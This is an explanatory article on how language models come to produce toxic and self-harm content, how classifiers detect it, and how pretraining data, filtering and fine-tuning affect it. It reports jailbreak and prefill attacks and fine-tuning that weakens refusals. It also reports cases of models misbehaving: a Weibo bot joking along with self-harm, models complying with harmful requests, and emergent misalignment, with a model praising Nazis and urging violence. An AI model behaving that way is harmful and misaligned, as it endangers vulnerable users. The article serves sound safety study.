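# Toxic and self-harm content in language model output: how it arises, how it is detected, and who is responsible for it

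## Harmful output and the path from model to reader

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies use such models to run chatbots, answer customers, tutor students and draft messages. Most of the text is harmless, but some is abusive or threatening, and some encourages or helps people to hurt themselves. Users sometimes work hard to get such text out of a model, but models also produce it in reply to ordinary messages.

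A model's output usually passes through two parties before it reaches a reader. The model provider trains the model or offers it as a service. The application operator builds the model into a product, such as the help window on a shop's website, and shows the output to others. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

### Two kinds of harm

Toxicity means abusive, hateful, threatening or demeaning language. Detection tools each use a narrower definition. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the home page of Perspective API, a free service that scores comments, defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion. Not every researcher accepts this definition. OpenAI's documentation for its moderation service separates harassment, which can have any target, from hate, which concerns groups defined by race, religion,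 disability and the like, so hateful text about chess players counts as harassment. Some toxicity is easy to spot because it consists of swearwords and slurs. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on harmful model output, distinguishes this explicit kind from implicit toxicity, which works through sarcasm, euphemism, metaphor or knowledge that writer and reader share.

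Self-harm content is text that encourages, assists or gives instructions for suicide or self-injury. The harm depends on what a person may do after reading the text and much less on its tone, so a kind, calm and polite reply can still help someone injure themselves. MLCommons, an industry body that publishes standard tests for AI systems, accordingly lists suicide and self-harm as a physical hazard in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, alongside violent crime, and lists hate as a nonphysical hazard.

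Comment Robert, a chatbot on the Chinese platform Weibo, replies uninvited to users' posts. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, collected about 4,100 exchanges that users had submitted to a community account and ran the bot's replies through Perspective API. The average scores for toxicity and insult were low. The researchers then read a subsample by hand, concentrating on exchanges that had upset the user, and found replies that went along with mentions of self-harm in a light, joking tone. Because users chose which exchanges to submit, the study does not show how often the bot did this. It does show that a dangerous reply can get a low toxicity score, because Perspective API was not built to look for self-harm. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, reviewed the published categories of 17 safety systems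 and benchmarks and list six for Perspective API: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat.

A reply can also withhold dangerous help and still be unkind in tone. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined how models word their refusals, and found more empathy and apology in refusals of self-harm requests than in any other group. Even so, around 40% of the self-harm refusals took a negative stance, which may shame a person who is already ashamed.

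The division is imprecise. A threat can be harmful even when it is worded politely, and a message that abuses someone by urging them to hurt themselves belongs to both kinds. Still, if a tool or training method works on one kind, that is little evidence that it will work on the other.

### Encouragement, instructions, discussion and prevention

Plenty of harmless text mentions suicide. Some of it is discussion, such as a summary of *Anna Karenina* or a history of a country's suicide rate. Some is prevention, which tries to keep a person safe, for instance by urging them to talk to someone they trust or by giving the number of a crisis line. Only encouragement and practical assistance are self-harm content. Encouragement presents self-harm to a person as reasonable, admirable or deserved, and practical assistance includes instructions.

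Not all published definitions draw the line there. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" intentional self-harm, and expressly excludes descriptions and facts. Microsoft defines its self-harm category by subject matter, as language related to physical actions intended to injure or kill oneself, and its service then grades severity. OpenAI has three categories, which cover text that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, text in which a speaker expresses an intention to do it, and text that encourages it or gives instructions. Because the first category includes depictions, it can cover a novel that portrays self-harm. OpenAI also warns that a refusal or other careful response can be flagged because it discusses harmful content, so an operator who blocks every flagged reply will sometimes block one that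 gives a crisis-line number.

Definitions of "self-harm" also vary in scope. The policy definition in *NodeSyn* (2026), a project that generates test questions for safety filters, includes eating disorders. The 2024 MLCommons definition includes both eating disorders and dangerous online challenges, but excludes fad diets that do no serious harm.

The intended reader also matters. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) contains a rule for deciding when a chatbot has discouraged self-harm. Refusing to provide methods counts, and so does writing the user a poem of support. The same poem doesn't count if the chatbot drafts it for the user to send to a friend.

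The words of a reply are often not enough to show whether it is harmful. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, a user mentions losing a job and being unable to pay rent, then asks where to buy an everyday item. The bad answer expresses sympathy and then names some shops. The shop names would be ordinary help for someone else, but OpenAI classes the answer as a violation because it ignores what the two parts of the message suggest together.

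### One reply, from training to screen

Suppose an online shoe shop runs a help chatbot, and a customer whose parcel is late for the third time sends it a furious message.

The model behind the chatbot first went through pretraining, in which it learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. That text includes quarrels in which people trade insults, so a base model, which has only been pretrained, can continue an angry exchange in the same way. The model therefore becomes able to produce harmful text at this stage. The provider can reduce this ability by filtering the text before training, though *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) notes that filters can misjudge dialect and reclaimed slurs.

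In post-training, the next stage, the provider trains the base model further on example conversations and on judgments about which replies are better, until it follows instructions, stays civil with angry customers and refuses harmful requests. This makes bad replies less likely, but the model can still write them. Anyone who later fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, can weaken the effects of post-training.

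The shop then writes its own instructions, telling the model to answer questions about orders, keep it short and be cheerful. OpenAI's models should rank these above the customer's requests and below OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI puts the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm at the highest level, "root", where neither the shop nor the customer can lift it. Avoiding swearwords is only a guideline, which the shop has some freedom to relax, and a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to set it aside. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the document. Instructions can also introduce harm. Dan and colleagues cite work in which instructions that gave a model a persona made its output more toxic.

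Now the customer presses "send". The application joins the message to the shop's instructions and to whatever came earlier in the conversation. For every token it knows, the model computes a probability that this token comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. If x is everything the model has received and t₁, t₂, …, tₙ are the tokens of the reply, then

P(reply | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

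The software usually picks each token with some randomness, so the same message can get a courteous answer thousands of times and a nasty one once. If one reply in 100,000 is bad, an application that sends a million replies a day will show its users about ten bad ones. Each token also depends on all those before it, so a bad opening becomes part of the input for the rest. Some methods shift the probabilities away from toxic continuations while the model is writing.

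The last place to catch a bad reply is a filter between the model and the screen. Usually this is a classifier, a model that assigns text a category or a score. The shop can run one on the customer's message, on the reply, or on both. OpenAI will return moderation scores together with a reply, but the model generates the reply as usual and the shop has to look at the scores before displaying anything. Timing matters a good deal here. Many applications stream, showing each piece of text as soon as it exists, and OpenAI's scores arrive only once the whole reply is finished. By then the customer has read it. (Streaming guards, which score a reply while the model is still writing it, address this gap.)

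The operator decides where the model's reply appears. It might be shown in a private chat window, sent in an email or, as with Comment Robert, posted under a stranger's post. OpenAI points out that in applications built on its service, the model cannot determine whether there is a user distinct from the developer, or how its output relates to what that user sees.

### Jailbreaks, accidents and the cases in between

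A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce content that its safety training should make it refuse. In an accidental failure, the model answers an ordinary request with abuse or dangerous advice because of something it learned in pretraining, post-training or later fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues group the research into the same two categories, which they call intentional exploitation and unintentional generation.

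Accidents can be very hard to foresee. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small fine-tuning datasets that read like normal training material but change a model's behaviour elsewhere. One of the eight target behaviours was recommending self-harm. Machine-learning researchers read a selection of the datasets and tried to predict a behaviour each would induce. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that reading the data first is poor protection, though the team searched for such datasets deliberately, so the results do not show how often a company would create one by accident.

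Testers looking for jailbreaks have to think like attackers, while those looking for accidental harmful output need large numbers of ordinary requests. Quite a few real cases fit neither category well, because the distinction depends on the user's intent, which can be mixed, change partway through, or be unrelated to the failure.

People can also bypass safety training without knowing it. Dan and colleagues describe research on "unintentional" jailbreaks, in which people with no bad purpose get unsafe answers more often when they write in a language that is scarce in the training data. A person in crisis who asks plainly for a method is also hard to classify. This user wants what the model should refuse, but has not tried to manipulate the model and is the one in danger. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind MLCommons' current benchmark, allows for this by writing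 test prompts as if from vulnerable users as well as malicious ones. However, the benchmark judges one reply to one message, and the paper acknowledges that this leaves out hazards that emerge over a longer dialogue, which matter for self-harm in particular. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request which looks ordinary by itself can mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress, sometimes from a separate conversation. An unsafe reply to such a request is not the result of a jailbreak if the user wasn't trying to get round anything, but it is not quite an accident either if the model had access to those earlier signs.

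### How to measure a classifier's mistakes

Most classifiers give each text a score, often between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the system treats any text scoring at or above it as harmful. Take 100 replies, of which human reviewers have judged 10 harmful under some stated definition. A classifier with a certain threshold sorts them like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
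|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags (9 of 90, or 10%). The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of harmful texts that it fails to flag (2 of 10, or 20%). Recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags (8 of 10, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful (8 of 17, or about 47%), so more than half of the texts this classifier flags are harmless.

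F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.47 × 0.80 / (0.47 + 0.80) ≈ 0.59.

F1 can be misleading. Suppose the operator raises the threshold until the classifier flags only 5 harmful replies and 1 harmless one. Precision rises to 83%, recall drops to 50%, and F1 rises to about 0.63, although the classifier now misses five harmful replies instead of two. That may be a good trade-off for mild rudeness, but it is hard to see how it could be for instructions on self-harm.

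AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it does not depend on a threshold. Ten harmful and 90 harmless replies make 900 pairs; if the harmful reply has the higher score in 810 of them, AUC is 0.90. Random guessing gives 0.5. A high AUC means that the classifier ranks texts well, but the operator still has to find a threshold that works.

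Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all texts that are harmful before any filtering. In the table this is 10%, far higher than one would expect in most applications. If only 10 in 10,000 replies were harmful, a classifier at the original threshold, with its 80% recall and 10% false-positive rate, would still catch 8 of the 10. But it would also flag 999 harmless replies, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged replies would be harmful.

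## Toxic text in pretraining data

During pretraining, a model's error on each token, known as the loss, depends on the probability it gave that token beforehand:

loss = −log P(true next token | all the tokens before it).

Suppose a forum post contains the words "he leaned over and called me a", followed by an insult. If the model gives that insult a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6 (using natural logarithms). Training then makes such insults more probable in similar contexts, and at 20% the loss falls to 1.6. The loss is calculated the same way for all text, so the model learns to imitate threats as well as cake recipes.

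To predict well, a model must also infer from very few words what kind of document it is continuing. An opening quotation mark could introduce a mayor's speech or a stranger's tirade. If the corpus contains both, the model gives some probability to each and will sometimes continue with the tirade. A harmless prompt can therefore lead to abuse that nobody requested, and a toxic prompt makes abuse much more likely. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model of that name, found that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of the prompt, although even very mild prompts produced some toxic text. *GLaM* also notes that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would be a serious problem for an application.

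### Toxic continuations of harmless openings

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) made the best-known early measurement in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each sentence in half, and gave the first half to a model to continue. They scored all the text for toxicity with Perspective API. About 77,000 of the openings scored below 0.5, which they counted as non-toxic, and about 22,000 scored higher.

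They tested GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 from OpenAI, and a model called CTRL in two settings, one for general web text and one for the style of Wikipedia. These were all base models. Each model wrote 25 continuations of every opening, of up to 20 tokens each, and the researchers calculated two measures:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all openings. It describes how bad the worst sample tends to be.
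- Toxicity probability is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

After toxic openings, GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 and a toxicity probability of 87%. After non-toxic openings, these fell to 0.52 and 50%. The other four models had toxicity probabilities between 44% and 60% after non-toxic openings.

It is easy to misread that 50% as meaning that half of GPT-3's output was toxic. If each sample has a probability p of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic text in n samples is

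1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 2% and n = 25, this is 1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 1 − 0.60, or about 40%. So a model that produces non-toxic text 98% of the time still fails this test on about two openings in five. If every opening is equally risky, a p of about 2.7% is enough to reach 50%. In practice some openings are much riskier than others, so the true average could be much higher. A model that always wrote abuse after half of the openings and never after the rest would also get 50%, though its output would be toxic on average half the time. An operator therefore can't use this measure to determine how often users will see something toxic.

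The choice of sentences also raises the measured toxicity. Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers of sentences from four ranges of toxicity scores, so sentences with a toxic second half were far more common in the test than on the web. Many of the "harmless" openings came from sentences that a human writer had finished with toxic text.

The models also produced toxic text without a prompt. Given only a start-of-text marker, all five generated at least one text with a toxicity score above 0.5 within about 100 samples. GPT-1, which was trained on books, did so in the fewest samples, and the researchers attributed this to the amount of toxic text in those books. CTRL in its Wikipedia setting was much less toxic than the other models without a prompt, but almost as toxic with one (44%). For 1,225 prompts, every model produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more. Some of these prompts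 were toxic themselves. Those that seemed harmless tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase, such as "full of".

The most direct evidence that the data caused the toxicity came from training GPT-2 further on about 150,000 more web documents. Training on non-toxic documents lowered its probability of producing toxic text after harmless openings from 48% to 23%, while training on toxic ones raised it to 77%. Blocking every word on a list of obscenities lowered the probability only from 48% to 43%, presumably because text can be abusive without containing obscenities.

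Researchers still use the same openings. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two small recent models: 6.5% of continuations from Gemma-3 4B and 6.4% from Qwen-3 1.7B were toxic before any correction. These are shares of individual continuations, judged by a different classifier, so they do not show whether models have improved since 2020.

### Audits of web corpora

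Gehman and colleagues also scored the documents these models learn from. In OpenWebText, the public collection from which they took their sentences, 2.1% of documents scored 0.5 or more. The share was 4.3% in the corpus OpenAI had built for GPT-2, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities. At least 63,000 documents in both collections had been shared in communities that Reddit later banned or restricted.

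Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is the raw material for many larger corpora. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, cite a 2021 audit that found hate speech on 2–6% of Common Crawl's pages and sexually explicit material on about 2%. The audit covered only 1% of the files in one release. Such a sample can give a decent average but may miss rare clusters, such as a single forum with thousands of toxic threads. To search a whole corpus rather than a sample, they built an index of 1.5 terabytes of text in Italian, German, Swiss German and French. Users can look up a phrase within two seconds, but they have to know which phrases to look for.

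None of these figures covers self-harm, but Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) included it in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. They used GPT-4 Omni to label a million English pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Other teams made C4 and FineWeb by filtering Common Crawl. For five kinds of harm, the labels separate pages that promote the harm from pages that only discuss it, such as news reports or recovery guides.

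| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote any of the five harms | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Promote hate or violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Promote self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Discuss self-inflicted harm | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

By these labels, all three corpora contain more pages promoting self-inflicted harm than pages promoting hate or violence, and pages promoting self-inflicted harm make up a larger share of FineWeb than of the unfiltered archive. Mendu and colleagues note that the makers of C4 and FineWeb filtered by hateful and sexual keywords, but a calmly written page praising extreme dieting contains none of these keywords. Quality filters also remove many shopping sites, which increases the share of health and personal writing.

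The self-harm figures are not very reliable, however. When human experts checked the labels on a test set, precision for this category was only 0.59, and the set contained just 12 pages that truly promoted self-inflicted harm. The test set also had an unusually high share of harmful pages, so precision on ordinary web pages is probably lower. The category is also broader than self-harm content as defined here. Extreme dieting or suicidal ideation made up 91% of it, and a person who writes about wanting to die is not necessarily encouraging suicide.

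The team then took about 10,000 passages from these pages, cut each one off where a harmful continuation seemed most likely, and had six base models of 1 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) complete them. The completed texts were harmful 76% of the time when the opening already promoted some harm, and about 10% of the time when it was safe. Among the harmful texts with safe openings, self-inflicted harm was the most common of the five categories. The rates were similar across the models, regardless of size.

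### What filters remove and what they cost

The crudest filter is a word list. The original C4 dataset excluded every page containing any word from a public list of obscenities, which removed some sex education along with the pornography. A classifier filter scores pages for toxicity and drops those above a threshold. Quality filters instead keep pages that resemble approved sources, such as Wikipedia and published books.

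Most developers remove little toxic text from their pretraining data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes simple filtering by web address or explicit profanity as the usual approach. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves detectors for individual harms to future work.

One reason to limit the filtering of toxic text is that it can make models perform worse. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered corpora, using Perspective API at five thresholds to filter for toxicity. At 0.95, the most lenient threshold, 98% of C4 remained and performance on question answering barely changed. At 0.5, 76% remained and performance was 2.0% lower on average, and at 0.3 the figures were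 61% and 2.7%. Heavier filtering made the models write less toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognising toxic text, even after further training on that task, which matters if the model is to be used for moderation.

The smaller amount of data can't fully explain the lost performance, because quality filters removed comparable amounts and improved question answering. But these filters also made the models' output more toxic. Toxic documents had higher quality scores on average than non-toxic ones, and books in particular were both well written and full of profanity and sex. In a separate test on another corpus, the Pile, leaving out books reduced toxic output by about 6%, while leaving out Wikipedia, only 2% of the data, increased it by about 4%.

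An inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic pages, gave the best results at recognising toxicity and also improved question answering by 1.7%. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend inverse filters to people building moderation models.

Filtering can also fail because a model can infer harmful knowledge from harmless statements. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an invented world of drugs and their effects. Statements that a drug has a dangerous side effect counted as safe, since patients need to know it, while statements that start from the dangerous effect and name a drug to cause it counted as harmful. The researchers deleted every harmful statement, trained a small model from scratch and taught it to refuse harmful questions. Attackers who could write the first word of its reply still got harmful answers 31% of the time, because the model had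 learned from the safe statements to infer which drug causes a given effect. Deleting all mention of dangerous effects almost eliminated this, but accuracy on harmless questions dropped from 73% to 54%. The model was tiny (135 million parameters) and real medical text is messier, but anyone trying to remove self-harm methods from a corpus without removing the safety warnings would face the same dilemma.

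### Adding toxic text on purpose

If filtering makes a model worse at recognising abuse, it might also make the model harder to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by deliberately adding toxic text to the pretraining data, which most developers try to avoid.

Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. Inside the model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space of many dimensions. A concept often corresponds to a direction in this space. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. The researchers call the largest overlap between one concept and any other its entanglement:

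Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with another one (or points exactly the opposite way). High entanglement is a nuisance for anyone who wants to suppress a concept, because a push against toxicity is then also a push against something else, possibly something useful.

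The researchers trained toy models to represent 12 features in four dimensions, with some features rare in the training data. The rare features were more entangled with other features than the common ones were, and the gap shrank as the researchers added examples of them. Entanglement was around 0.8 in the trained models, compared with the √(8/44), or about 0.43, that perfectly even spacing would give. By analogy, a language model trained on very little abusive text may not represent abuse as distinct from other concepts.

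For the main experiment, the researchers trained copies of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every copy got the same amount of clean text from C4, so a worse result could not be due to having less of it. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, in proportions from 0 to 25%. They trained each version twice, using 20 to 26 billion tokens per run.

Adding 4chan data hardly affected general knowledge. With the total number of tokens held equal, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gets 25%, was 31.2% with no 4chan data and 32.8% with 20%. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity also distinguished toxic from harmless text slightly better in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the one with none, which is consistent with the idea that toxic data gives a model a clearer concept of toxicity.

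The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Prompting added an instruction to be respectful before the text. For steering, they found the directions associated with toxicity in 30 of the model's components and pushed the activity away from them during writing, at one of three strengths. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it on pairs of answers in which one is better. The researchers then used Perspective API to score the models' continuations of prompts from Toxigen, which contains statements about 13 demographic groups, and from RealToxicityPrompts. In the table, toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and loss is the average prediction error on ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

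| Correction | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
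| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With any of the corrections, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. Weak steering took 33 points off its Toxigen score but only 5 off the clean model's. The weakly steered 4chan model was also less toxic than the clean model under *strong* steering, and it lost much less of its ability to predict text (a loss of 2.65 against 2.88). Strong steering makes both models much worse at predicting text. A loss of 3.23 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 25 equally likely tokens, compared with 13 for the clean model before any steering.

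The DPO results matter most for practice, since commercial developers use similar methods. On Toxigen, DPO lowered the toxicity score to 38.9 for the clean model, 33.9 for the model trained with 5% 4chan data and 27.5 for the one with 10%. The score was about the same at 15% (26.9), then rose at 20%. Steering also worked best at around 10%. Supervised fine-tuning showed the same pattern, but the gain was under two points, too small to support much of a conclusion. The researchers do not present 10% as a general rule and advise developers to find their own figure.

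They also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, using an automated search for wording that makes a model comply. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the model trained with 10% 4chan data. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%, respectively. The last two figures differ by only 15 requests, which could well be chance. Strong steering also reduces the second model's fluency more, and a less coherent model may fail to give harmful answers for that reason alone. These results are therefore weak evidence that toxic pretraining data protects against jailbreaks.

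The main result looks solid for what the researchers tested, but they used only one small model, one source of toxic text and one grader, Perspective API, whose definition of toxicity they also adopted. Neither prompt set was designed to test for self-harm encouragement. The benefit also depends entirely on keeping steering on. A company that runs its own model can do that, but anyone who downloads the weights can turn steering off, and would then have a more toxic model than one trained without the toxic text.

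### Later evidence

Later work tests the idea in other ways rather than repeating the experiment on a much larger model. The closest support comes from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), in which Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on text graded for safety from 0 (safest) to 5. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests after post-training and then harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. The rate was 38.8% with ordinary web data, but 43.8% with only the safest text. Rewriting moderately harmful pages to explain the danger lowered it to 33.6%, and adding examples of refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. The models therefore benefited from training on text about harmful subjects, but in these later versions the text included explanations, unlike raw 4chan data. Compliance with harmful requests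 is also not the same as toxicity.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that adding invented documents in which AI systems make good choices improved AI systems' behavior more than just removing discussion of AI systems behaving badly.

Results on dangerous knowledge are the opposite. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological weapons left models ignorant of the subject and that this was hard to undo. It also raises the question of why filtering works there but apparently not for toxicity. One plausible answer is that a model can't give out a technical procedure it has never learned, while it can pick up rudeness from almost any text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens about medicine made it *easier* to train the model to refuse medical questions. It gives a similar explanation, that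 the model only had to recognize that the words were unfamiliar. That doesn't work for abuse, because abuse is mostly made of ordinary words.

Self-harm content probably includes both knowledge and something closer to toxicity. Instructions are knowledge, so filtering might help, although a model might still derive them by reversing safe statements. Encouragement is closer to toxicity because it depends on attitude and needs no special vocabulary. This is an inference from the two sets of results, and an experiment on self-harm text could disprove it.

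The largest contrary result comes from *DATE-LM* (2025), which reports that a small proportion of unsafe examples made several models less safe. One of them was Llama 3.1 8B, which is eight times the size of Olmo-1B. On one test of harmful requests, its rate of unsafe answers was 62% with harmless training data and 86% with the unsafe examples mixed in. However, *DATE-LM* used the examples to further train an existing model and did not correct it afterwards. Li and colleagues also found more toxicity before correction, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that harmful text may be useful early in training if thorough post-training follows, but that it does harm when it comes at the end.

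### Labelling harmful text instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep the harmful text and label it. In the simplest version, the developer puts a tag such as "toxic" or "non-toxic" in front of each document during training, then puts the "non-toxic" tag in front of the user's prompt. Gehman and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 in a short extra round of training, and the toxicity probability after harmless openings fell only from 48% to 44%.

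Tags seem to work better when the model sees them throughout pretraining. Li and colleagues compared two such methods with their own. One labelled text as toxic or non-toxic in plain words. It reduced the Toxigen score to 19.0, about as low as strong steering of the clean model did, but barely reduced the RealToxicityPrompts score (30.1, against 31.2 with no correction).

Maini and colleagues scattered a warning token through unsafe passages so that the model learned to predict it wherever text was turning harmful. As the model writes, software can compare several possible continuations, look one token ahead, and discard the half most likely to produce the warning. Together with the rewritten and moral texts, this reduced compliance with harmful requests to about 8% after the mathematics fine-tuning. When the researchers introduced the token only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%.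 Li, Tang and colleagues inserted a label, "safe" or "unsafe", after every hundred words or so, with an instruction to stop after "unsafe". The model learned to label its own output in the same way. In their invented medical world, the attack then succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 31% after filtering, with no loss of accuracy on harmless questions.

All these methods depend on a classifier to write the labels, so the model also learns the classifier's mistakes. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, avoided this by using the web address each page came from. For the first 90% of training, each document began with its site's name. The last 10% used plain text so that the model would also work without a name. Putting "en.wikipedia.org" before the prompt made a 1.6-billion-parameter model several times less likely to produce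 toxic text than an ordinary model with no address. The address had some effect even on a model trained in the usual way, presumably because web pages mention Wikipedia often enough for a model to learn what its articles are like. An address is an imprecise label, since one site can host both a support group and the people who torment its members, but it takes no extra work to collect.

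## Fine-tuning side effects and harmful replies to ordinary requests

Changing a model or its instructions after post-training can make harmful replies more likely again. The people who make these changes often intend no harm. They may only want a model that writes better summaries, replies in Welsh or has more personality.

### Harmless training data and weaker refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model answer requests that it used to refuse, even if the new training data contains nothing harmful. *Safe LoRA* (2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 87% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers.

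Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied 138 versions of eight chat models, fine-tuned on five harmless datasets. Three of the datasets pair general instructions with direct answers (Alpaca, Dolly and the programming set Code-Alpaca). Of the other two, one covers only school mathematics and the other only medical exam questions. Most runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power because it leaves a model's existing parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Each run used only 1,600 examples. For four of the models, the table gives the share of harmful requests each complied with, as judged by another AI model.

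| Model | Before | After instruction data | After single-task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 22–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% |

The single-task data did little damage, except that mathematics data raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed compliance by up to 26 points, so an operator can't rely on someone else's test of the same model and dataset.

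The models whose refusals had weakened still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but the distinction had less effect on how they started their answers. The researchers tested this by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, for each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe still worked almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models (AUC of at least 0.998). At the last token before the reply, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models whose refusals had weakened.

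This suggests that fine-tuning weakens refusals because responses in instruction datasets nearly always start answering immediately, and training on them makes the model more likely to do the same. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns a harmful request into a refusal, which would explain why refusals are fragile and why developers can restore them. The probe results fit this account but don't prove it, since a probe detects what information is present, not whether the model uses it.

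Teaching a model a new language can also weaken its refusals. Dan and colleagues describe an experiment in which LoRA training on a low-resource language did this without any harmful data. They also cite work in which a small toxic dataset in one language made a model less safe in others, apparently because languages share some of the parameters that matter for safety. Some fine-tuning methods are designed to preserve refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that its method kept the attack success rate close to zero in tests where ordinary LoRA training on harmful data let more than 70% of attacks succeed.

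Weaker refusals matter only when someone asks for something harmful. For example, if a shoe shop fine-tunes its chatbot on friendly customer emails, the chatbot may become more likely to give a method of self-harm to a customer in crisis who explicitly asks for one.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow training on bad examples can make a model hostile in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. About 20% of its answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The researchers called this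 effect emergent misalignment.

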